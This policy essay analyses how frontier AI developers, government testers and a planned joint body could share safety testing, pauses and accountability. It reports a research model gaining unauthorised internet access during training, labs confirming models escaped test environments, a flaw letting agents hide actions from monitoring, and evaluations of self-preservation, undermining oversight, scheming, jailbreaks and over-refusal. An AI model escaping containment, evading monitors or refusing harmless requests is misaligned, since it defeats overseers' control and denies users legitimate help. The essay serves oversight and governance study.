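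Even justified pauses would add up. If six developers each had one failure a year and each failure took 11 days to fix, every company would pause for 66 days a year under the joint scheme, compared with 11 if each paused only for its own failures. Companies would lose less time if the others had to pause only related work, and if each could resume as soon as it showed that its own model did not have the problem. Companies would also need to know that competition law allowed them to slow down together.

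### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI could pause its own work in September 2026 without anyone else's agreement. On 20 September, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet during a training exercise that should have run offline. An automatic stop failed, and staff halted the exercise by hand two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools. It planned to resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and running further attacks on its own defences. Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days.

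One chain of command covered the model, the staff and the computers. OpenAI's usual route for safety decisions is also short. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The company also had some practice, because after an earlier security incident in July, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it had paused some of its research and then decided separately when each type of work could safely restart.

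The September pause applied only to OpenAI, so its competitors could keep training. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, OpenAI would have notified them, and they would have paused similar work. Even without a joint pause, a quick warning would have let each company check its own offline training for the same gap. The FMF agreement already allows such warnings.

During the pause, OpenAI proposed a rule that would partly solve the problem of who calls a stop. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Work would then stop by default at agreed points, without anyone having to call for a stop. Someone would still have to decide whether the documentation was good enough,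 and if the developer decides for itself, a company in a hurry may accept a weak argument.

An outside check is more practical before a restart than before a stop, because a pause of 11 days leaves time for one. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had restarted.

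## Who has the lead when several bodies share testing

By 2026, several organisations could be testing the same frontier model. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft gives its models to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) before release, and also works with the FMF and contributes to MLCommons. If they all missed a dangerous ability, each could truthfully say that it had handled only part of the work.

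### Many hands

Many officials contribute to a government decision, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to ask of each official whether that person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He was dissatisfied with blaming the person at the top, because that may punish someone who knew nothing and could have changed nothing. He was also dissatisfied with blaming the whole group, because that treats people who objected the same as people who caused the harm.

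Thompson was writing about governments, where most officials have a common superior. Rival companies and a government agency don't, so the problem is probably worse when they share a test.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the most widely used definition of accountability. It describes a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a board. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a long system card has explained its conduct, but it is not yet accountable under this definition, because its readers cannot compel it to answer questions or penalise it for bad answers.

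Four roles are easy to confuse when organisations share a test:

- **Doing the work**, such as writing the questions or running the model.
- **Deciding**, such as approving the questions or setting the pass mark.
- **Being consulted**, which means giving advice that others may ignore.
- **Answering for the outcome**, which means explaining a failure to someone who can impose consequences.

Many people can do the work or give advice without much harm. Answering for the outcome is the role most easily left unassigned, because a committee can hand out tasks and count votes without saying who will explain a mistake a year later. Whoever has lead responsibility must both see that the task is done and answer for the outcome.

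### The overlap between SAFA and CAISI

CAISI already leads the government's unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also works on testing guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards and coordinates with defence and intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, lists these duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which also gives the unit's new name.

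CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024, and the government has since renegotiated their terms (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The agreements let government testers examine a model before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026).

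Li reports that some members of SAFA's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up and want to add tests to the ones it runs. Their doubt seems reasonable, since Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

In September 2026 the planners had three main options, and each would put responsibility in a different place.

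SAFA could run its own tests. A second tester adds most when it works independently, but its presence can also make the first one less careful. Suppose a single tester would catch 80% of dangerous abilities. If two testers work independently but each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 50%, together they will miss 25%, compared with 20% for the single tester. With these invented numbers, the second tester helps only if each still catches more than about 55%.

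SAFA could instead add tests to CAISI's. CAISI would then be the natural lead for the shared tests, and SAFA's staff would need to know exactly what CAISI had covered. That could be difficult because the agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so SAFA's staff might be unable to learn whether an apparent gap in CAISI's testing was real.

The simplest option is for SAFA to certify auditors and run no tests itself. SAFA would be responsible for the competence of the auditors it approved, and each auditor for its own results. Nobody would be responsible for checking that the tests together cover every serious danger, unless SAFA assigned that job in its standards.

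Dividing the testing by type of danger might work with any of the three. CAISI could lead on the national-security risks it already has instructions to cover. SAFA could lead on signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Hassabis wanted these tested, and NIST's examples of CAISI's priorities don't include them. Someone would still have to decide who leads on borderline cases, such as a model that hides its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

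### Who holds each decision

The grid below shows each party's part in the five testing decisions, for SAFA as planned and for the US arrangements in late 2026. "Assigned" means a party makes the decision alone, at least for its own tests. "Shared" means several parties have a part and public sources don't show whose view prevails. "Empty" means public sources show no defined part for the party.

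| Decision | Developer | Joint body (SAFA) | Government tester (CAISI) | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | Shared: chooses its own tests | Shared: would set benchmarks for which models need evaluation | Assigned: leads the government's unclassified national-security tests | Empty |
| How to test it | Shared: sets up its own tests | Shared: would write testing standards | Shared: writes guidelines and helps with voluntary standards | Shared: some bring their own methods |
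| Who runs the test | Shared: runs its own and admits others | Empty: planners undecided | Shared: tests under voluntary agreements | Shared: tests when a developer gives access |
| Who sees the results | Assigned: decides what to publish about its own tests | Empty: plans cover incident reports, not test results | Shared: gives feedback to developers, but others in government control publication | Shared: some publish their own reports |
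| What happens after a bad result | Assigned: applies its own policy | Empty: powers undefined | Empty: nobody has to follow its advice | Empty |

The second row is the most crowded. It includes the FMF's technical reports and NIST's guidelines, and the international network of government testing institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, UK AISI announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would also develop practices with companies, without trying to make them compulsory. SAFA's standards would add another set. The overlap does little harm while the documents agree, but if two of them conflict, testers have nobody to decide which one to follow.

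The bottom row has the opposite problem. It clearly names one party, but that is the company whose product has just done badly. The government can step in, as it did with Claude Fable 5, but CAISI does not make that decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the shutdown and that its findings had little influence on what followed. Yet Kessler, an official from a different bureau, told Congress when questioned that assessing the risks was a job for CAISI. If both accounts are right, CAISI did some of that work but had little say in the decision.

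An empty cell can be justified. For example, outside auditors probably shouldn't decide what happens after a bad result, since a company could then pressure them over a launch date. The grid has no row for the more worrying gap, which is that none of the four columns includes a duty to compare everyone's tests and look for what they all leave out.

### Joint tests with a named lead

Governments have had more practice than companies at naming a lead. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, has run three joint exercises, and the US institute (US AISI, which later became CAISI) and its UK counterpart have tested two unreleased models together.

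| Exercise | Who led | What they tested | Main problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore together | Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and 14 languages | Different software settings gave different scores |
| Second network exercise, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan for languages, UK for cyberattacks | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages; Mistral Large on cyber tasks | Subjective grading; errors by automated graders |
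| Third network exercise, July 2025 | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, UK for cyberattacks | AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks | Ambiguous tasks, faulty translations and broken test environments |
| US-UK test, autumn 2024 | Each institute for its own tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release | Short access; UK biology findings unpublished |
| US-UK test, December 2024 | Each institute for its own tests | OpenAI's o1 before release | An early version that had trouble using tools |

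The pilot shows how shared testing can uncover a mistake. Three institutes gave the same model the same primary-school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the US test. In *A Pilot Testing Exercise*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way the software extracted answers. After the teams shared their code and logs, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

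On a reading test, the three institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the model. The US team spent more time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 with them, against 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with the UK's. The three co-leads could report all these results because the pilot had no pass mark. If a model had needed 80 to go on sale, someone would have had to decide whose instructions counted.

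The network divided the work more sharply in the second exercise. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the other members checked the answers in the languages they knew. Some of the questions came from MLCommons' AILuminate. The human reviewers found mistakes by the automated graders, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The UK ran the cyber tests after agreeing on the set-up with the others. According to International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), using one set of instructions and one software tool from the start saved time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling results. Although someone had to choose the tool, sharing it may have helped more than having a named lead.

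Nine participants joined the third exercise: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States did not take part, although the cyber testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the strand on leaks and fraud, France and Kenya contributed tasks, Singapore ran the main tests, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's judgements of the English answers. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each language, and on average one passed about 46% and the other about 23%.

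Those low scores reflect more than unsafe behaviour, because an agent failed if it helped with a fraud but also if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. The participants also disagreed about some tasks, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some reviewers gave a pass or fail to cases that others marked as impossible to judge. The participants discussed these cases during the exercise, but Seah and colleagues recommend settling them beforehand. A lead could do that in an afternoon if it had the power to decide and not only to organise discussions.

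In the cyber strand, the UK, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and members including Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. These tasks were still solvable another way, but the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were.

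The published accounts of this exercise disagree about one result. The full report says that a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more random, hurt Model E's performance and barely affected Model F's, but the summary on UK AISI's website reverses the two models. The accounts also differ slightly on who led the exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan among the leaders, while the full report names only Singapore and the UK. These discrepancies are small, but a reader who notices the swapped models knows to ask UK AISI for a correction because it led the cyber strand and published the summary.

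Members can also take up a problem that an exercise leaves unresolved. In the third exercise, agents sometimes mishandled sensitive data during harmless tasks with no attacker involved. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a joint evaluation of that risk alone in June 2026. The UK now coordinates the network as a whole. It took on the role when the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

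In the two US-UK exercises, each institute ran its own tests on models before release, and the two compared methods and findings. This went further than the countries' 2024 agreement, which planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) label every set of results with the name of the institute that produced it. Readers can therefore see that the UK institute chose to withhold its biology findings, while the US institute published its own.

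Keeping the tests separate also gave a fuller picture of o1, because either set of results alone would have given a misleadingly simple idea of how it compared with older models. On the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best older model. On the UK institute's easier private and public challenges, o1 solved 79%, compared with 90% for the best older model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn against treating such comparisons as a reliable ranking.

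Neither institute took responsibility for the release. Both reports state that nobody should read the findings as a sign that a model is safe or suitable to launch. This limit is fair for a short test of a few dangers, but it leaves the developer responsible for everything the test did not cover.

These exercises are encouraging but not strong evidence for naming a lead. The network never ran the same test with and without one. Its members mostly wanted to improve their methods, and no company risked losing a launch. A lead may have much more trouble settling a disagreement about OpenAI's next model than one about Telugu grammar.

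### The AI Safety Fund's change of manager

The AI Safety Fund has always had a single manager, first the Meridian Institute and then the FMF. When the FMF and its partners announced the fund in October 2023, they chose Meridian, an independent non-profit, to administer it. An advisory committee was to include outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian closed in 2025, and the FMF took over management of the fund.

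The handover kept the fund going and made clear who ran it, but it removed a useful separation. While Meridian managed the money, the FMF and the philanthropic donors could question it as outsiders and look for another manager. In Bovens's terms, Meridian was the actor and the funders were its forum. Now the FMF runs the fund and also answers to a board of companies whose models the grants may examine. A researcher with an embarrassing finding about a member's model might reasonably worry that it would hurt their chances of another grant.

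Even if the FMF would not punish anyone, it could reduce the worry by letting experts without ties to its members choose the grants, and by giving the other donors a right to see why an application failed. A joint body that writes down these arrangements at the start will have less to renegotiate if the organization that manages it suddenly closes.

### When a shared test misses a danger

Suppose a shared cyberattack test has 50 tasks, and any model that solves 25 or more needs stronger safeguards. SAFA's working group wrote the tasks, CAISI ran them, and an auditor checked that the developer had supplied the right version of the model. The model solves 20 tasks, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. Two months later, criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network.

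An investigation finds that nine of the 30 failed tasks had faulty environments, a share well within the range found in the network's third exercise. The model solves six of the nine once they are repaired, so its true score was 26.

Under a shared lead, every participant has a reasonable defence. SAFA's drafters can point out that they did not run the test. CAISI's staff used the environments they received. The auditor confirmed the model's version, which was all it had agreed to do. The developer relied on a result that three other organisations had helped to produce. Each may publish a statement, but nobody has to explain why the faults went unnoticed or find out which other models were given the same broken test.

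If the participants had named CAISI as the lead for this test, its staff would have to collect every participant's logs, establish what went wrong and publish an account within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. They would also have to explain why nobody confirmed that a capable tester could complete each task. A congressional committee could question them, and the participants could choose another lead if the answers were poor. CAISI would also have to retest the other models, which is more urgent than deciding whom to blame.

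Thompson's objection to punishing the person at the top is much weaker here because the named lead would not take all the blame. If the drafters knew about the faults and kept quiet, CAISI would say so in its account, and SAFA would have to answer for them. The developer would still answer for its decision to release the model, including whether a score of 20 was close enough to the limit to justify more caution.

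Naming a lead works only if the lead has the powers it needs to do its job. CAISI would need the right to see SAFA's drafts and the developer's logs, enough staff to check the environments, and permission to delay the test until the environments worked. Without these, the main effect of naming CAISI as lead would be that the other participants could blame it when something went wrong. Nobody in the government or the companies currently has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer points out, so it would have to obtain these powers by agreement or from Congress.

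### The risk of relying on one lead

A single lead could fail, or come under the control of the people it is supposed to check. CAISI's recent history lends some support to this objection. In April 2026, the White House removed the unit's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, though NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. SAFA would face pressure from its founders, who build the models that its standards would cover.

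The objection is a decisive reason not to let only one organisation test, but a much weaker reason not to make one organisation answerable for whether the testing was adequate. A lead can be required to explain the overall result while other testers keep their own access, their own methods and the right to publish a disagreement. The US-UK work on o1 came close to this arrangement, although neither institute had overall responsibility. UK AISI also continued to find vulnerabilities during CAISI's difficult spring and summer, and OpenAI and Anthropic listed them in the public documents for their new models.

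The participants could name a deputy in advance to take over automatically if the lead missed a deadline or lost its access to a model. The deputy should have a different funder and employer from the lead, because a problem that disabled the lead might otherwise disable the deputy too. UK AISI could be CAISI's deputy on some tests, but probably not on those that use classified American information.

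Fixed terms would make capture harder, since a company would have to win over a new lead every few years. But each new lead would need time to learn the tests. For a danger that changes as quickly as cyberattacks, a term of two or three years seems more sensible than an annual rotation.

Dividing the lead by subject, as the network did, limits the damage from any one failure. For example, a captured lead for cyberattacks could not suppress a result about biological viruses. But a danger may not fit clearly within any one subject and go untested, so one named person should keep the complete list of dangers and ask, before each major release, who has tested for each of them. That person would need the right to a written answer, but not a laboratory or a vote.

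## Commercial rivalry and competition law

Even a well-chosen lead organisation depends on competing companies for models, staff and honest results. Each company benefits most if it reaches the market first while its rivals test thoroughly, so a member may support a shared test in public but weaken it in committee. An agreement binding every company could prevent this, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

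### How rivalry enters a committee

A company can withhold test results without breaking any rule, because sharing through the FMF is voluntary. Suppose it tries a draft cyberattack test on its next model and gets an alarming score. If it tells the working group, the other members learn that the test can detect a problem, but also that the model may be late.

A company can also favour questions that its own model handles well. Suppose a working group has 100 candidate questions and will use 50, and one company's model answers 70 safely. If the group chose at random, the model would score about 70%. If the company's engineer knew which questions the model answers safely, they could argue for 50 of those 70, and the model would score 100%. Each question might be reasonable, so colleagues would have little reason to object.

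A company with a launch coming up can benefit from delaying a standard until after the launch, even if the standard later passes. If the board meets every three months, one failed vote may be enough. Simcoe found that commercial participation slowed internet standards more than it slowed advisory papers, which suggests that companies fight harder when a document affects sales.

Companies can free ride without any ill will. Suppose a virology test costs $600,000 to write and is worth $200,000 to each of six companies. No company would pay for it alone, but if all six split the bill, each pays $100,000 and gains $100,000 overall. A company that expects the other five to go ahead anyway gains even more by contributing nothing. In the FMF, expert time is scarcer than money, so a member can free ride by paying its full fee but sending someone too junior to be much help.

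A large company may want a test to be expensive. A $2 million evaluation hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue, but it could keep a start-up off the market. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. Motives are hard to judge because a company that cares about safety and a company that wants fewer competitors may ask for the same demanding test.

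### When honest testing survives

A table of payoffs shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two companies, A and B, can each test honestly or game the test, for example by hiding a bad result to launch sooner. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B tests honestly | B games the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests honestly** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
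| **A games the test** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gets one more point by gaming the test than by being honest, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore game the test and get 2 points each, although they would each have got 3 if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the result. If a company that games the test has a probability d of being caught and losing F, honesty is the better choice when d × F is greater than 1. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is everything a company earns by cheating successfully. If outside testers raise the chance to one in two, a penalty just above 2 is enough.

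Repeated testing can also encourage honesty, because the companies will meet again at the next release. Suppose each tests honestly until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then games every later test. Cheating gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. If each company values a round at δ times the one before it, both keep testing honestly when δ is at least 0.5. If cheating is discovered only after two rounds, δ has to be at least 0.71. Fast detection therefore matters a good deal. A company that thinks its next model will decide the race, however, has little reason to care about later rounds.

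The table may also overstate the payoff from gaming the test while the other company tests honestly. If customers punish unsafe products, that payoff might be 2.5 instead of 4. Each company would then do best by matching the other, whether that means testing honestly or gaming the test. In this case a joint body needs no penalties, as long as it can assure each company that the other is testing properly.

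According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. The same law firm reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments. Although accidents are not the same as cheating, these escapes suggest that the incentives had not produced enough care.

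### The 2025 mutual evaluation

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's public models, and each published its findings on 27 August. This exercise, which had no committee, provides the best evidence on how rivals behave when they test each other.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
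| Subjects | Flattery, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation and undermining oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, made-up answers and scheming |
| Good results | o3 was often as good as Anthropic's own models or better | Claude was the best at keeping to its original instructions when users pushed against them |
| Bad results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude was weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks |

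Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through their public application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software use a model directly. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests, but neither gave the other an unreleased model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that the companies also exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

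Anthropic's main method was to have one AI model play a user in thousands of simulated conversations while another scored the replies. In some of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with bomb recipes or planning attacks, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery, and sometimes a model encouraged a simulated user's delusions. But o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, refusing in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

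OpenAI (2025) found a similar trade-off in tests for made-up answers. Anthropic's Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided many false statements but made the models less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong. A committee would have favoured Anthropic by scoring only false statements and OpenAI by scoring only refusals.

The tests were also biased by which company built them, though not always in favor of that company's models. OpenAI built one set of conversations from prompts that had worked against particular models of its own. Claude did very well on them, but OpenAI pointed out that Claude might have weaknesses those prompts didn't test. Anthropic used Claude models to run and score its conversations. It hid the tested model's name from the scorer, which helps, but a scorer may still give higher scores to answers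 in a familiar style.

Both companies reported results that were unflattering to themselves, which is encouraging, but the stakes were low. All the models were already on sale, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, and neither company had agreed to delay anything because of a bad result. Anthropic's testers could not see the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because it did not work with their tools. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

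The two companies disagreed a little about how much work the tests had been. OpenAI found them straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard tools. Bowman and colleagues thought that close coordination took a lot of organising, and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought that publishing the test materials would be easier to extend to other developers. That seems right for tests that can be public, but publishing would not work for questions that must stay secret.

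### The dispute over API access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude between the tests and the reports. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic announced the decision on 1 August 2025, after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that comparing AI systems was standard practice and improved safety.

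The line between safety testing and product development is not very clear. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* describes OpenAI comparing Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and dangerous subjects such as self-harm. The coding results would help a product team and the self-harm results would help a safety team, and the same access to Claude can provide both.

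Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the dispute unrelated to the joint exercise, and that Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety staff to keep their access. The dispute may well have been unrelated, since it involved a different team at OpenAI. Even so, the tester's access depended on the goodwill of the company it was testing. A contract could avoid this by giving a named safety team its own account and barring the other company from closing it over an unrelated dispute.

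### What two companies could do without a committee

OpenAI and Anthropic later tried to write such a contract. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the data. Mint describes the talks as under way in September 2026, but the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, places them before that year's series of security incidents. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports secondhand that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

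One plausible reason is the risk that the tester would copy the model. The ban on keeping data addresses this, but the model's developer would find it hard to check that the tester had complied. Another is legal liability. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a danger and OpenAI launched anyway, an injured customer could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed in September that labs test each other's models before release, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". He presumably meant this as an advantage, but a company's lawyers may see it as a reason not to ask for the warning.

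A two-company agreement could still provide for testing before launch for a fixed number of days, on versions with and without safeguards, and a written reply to each finding. The companies could change a faulty test in an afternoon, without waiting for a board. They could also publish their test questions for smaller developers to use.

Such deals become harder to manage as more companies join. Six companies would need 15 separate contracts to cover every pair, while a joint body would need only six. The two companies in a deal also have no neutral party to settle disagreements, and each can retaliate if it dislikes a report. If both have something to hide, they may go easy on each other, and outsiders would see two reassuring reports with no sign of a problem.

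### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some companies' safety rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

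The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework state more broadly that some protections do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Anthropic's policy used to include a footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, Anthropic's decision to delay its work would depend partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors.

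There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's restrictions may protect nobody and drive its customers to a less careful supplier. But the clauses also make it easier for companies to lower their standards one after another. Company B may relax its rules in response to A, and C in response to B. In the payoff table, this is the move from the top left corner to the bottom right.

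A company's decision to relax a rule also depends on its view of a competitor that it knows little about and has every reason to think badly of. A joint body could help by checking whether the competitor's safeguards really are weaker before anyone relaxes a rule. Companies could agree to this modest role without giving up control of their own launches.

### The cartel objection

Companies outside a joint body worry instead that its members will cooperate too closely. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused a few dominant companies of trying to set the rules for everyone else. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* calls this "a cartel by any other name". Gomez wrote before the plan for SAFA became public, so he was criticising the companies' wider push to coordinate,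 including Amodei's request for relief from competition law.

Gomez's main comparison is with credit rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised three firms whose ratings would count under its rules, without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. The SEC recognised several more firms over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three. Those three later gave top ratings to mortgage securities that helped cause the financial crisis. The comparison suits SAFA's plan to accredit auditors quite well. If the labs pay the auditors and the labs' own body decides who may be one, a strict auditor could lose both its clients and its accreditation.

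Developers of open models, whose files anyone can download, cannot add a filter to copies that other people run or withdraw a model after release. A standard that requires real-time monitoring would therefore exclude them, however well their models scored. Such a rule might still be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. SAFA could reduce the suspicion by stating the result it wants, such as a maximum success rate for attackers, and letting developers choose how to achieve it. An open model that missed the target would then fail for a reason that outsiders could check. The commentator aicentral adds in the essay *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company that helps set a threshold can affect when a competitor's model clears it.

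The labs reply that working together on safety is ordinary and necessary. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that coordination would give the industry enough time to work safely, and that people get frightened when they think some companies may not do the right thing. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared this cooperation to airlines helping each other on safety. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because airlines work under a public regulator that can ground their planes.

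Cohere has a commercial interest too, since it competes with the large labs for business customers. Its objection is narrower than the word "cartel" suggests. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, and that he told a Toronto conference the solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry. In November Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. This international declaration includes a commitment to common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Cohere therefore seems willing to follow shared standards if it has a say in them.

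Government supervision would have answered part of the objection, but other companies opposed it. Li reports that the White House's draft order for a public-private body stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed new AI regulation. Stan reports only that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since Huang informally advises President Trump and may have helped turn officials against the draft. But the evidence does not show that either man's opposition was decisive.

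Huang had a business reason for his view, because Nvidia sells chips to companies that might buy fewer if development slowed. Whatever the two men's motives, the three labs went on to plan a body without federal oversight, which made the cartel objection harder to dismiss.

### What US competition law allows

Whether a joint body is legally a cartel depends on what its members agree to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or simply limiting output, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

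Lawyers worry because a business injured by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses, and the government can prosecute executives for the worst kinds of agreement. A safety motive is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a defendant cannot claim under the rule of reason that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar claim.

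The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research and standards work some antitrust protection. Companies in a joint research venture can notify the government of their plans. Courts must then apply the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from the activities the companies disclosed. A 2004 amendment extended this protection to standards organisations. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* considers the protection only partial for agreements to slow down AI.

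The 2004 amendment protects standards organisations but not the companies that take part in them. It also covers only organisations whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A forum of six companies would probably struggle to meet these requirements, though it might qualify as a research venture. Congress therefore gives the most protection to bodies whose procedures are most likely to slow them down.

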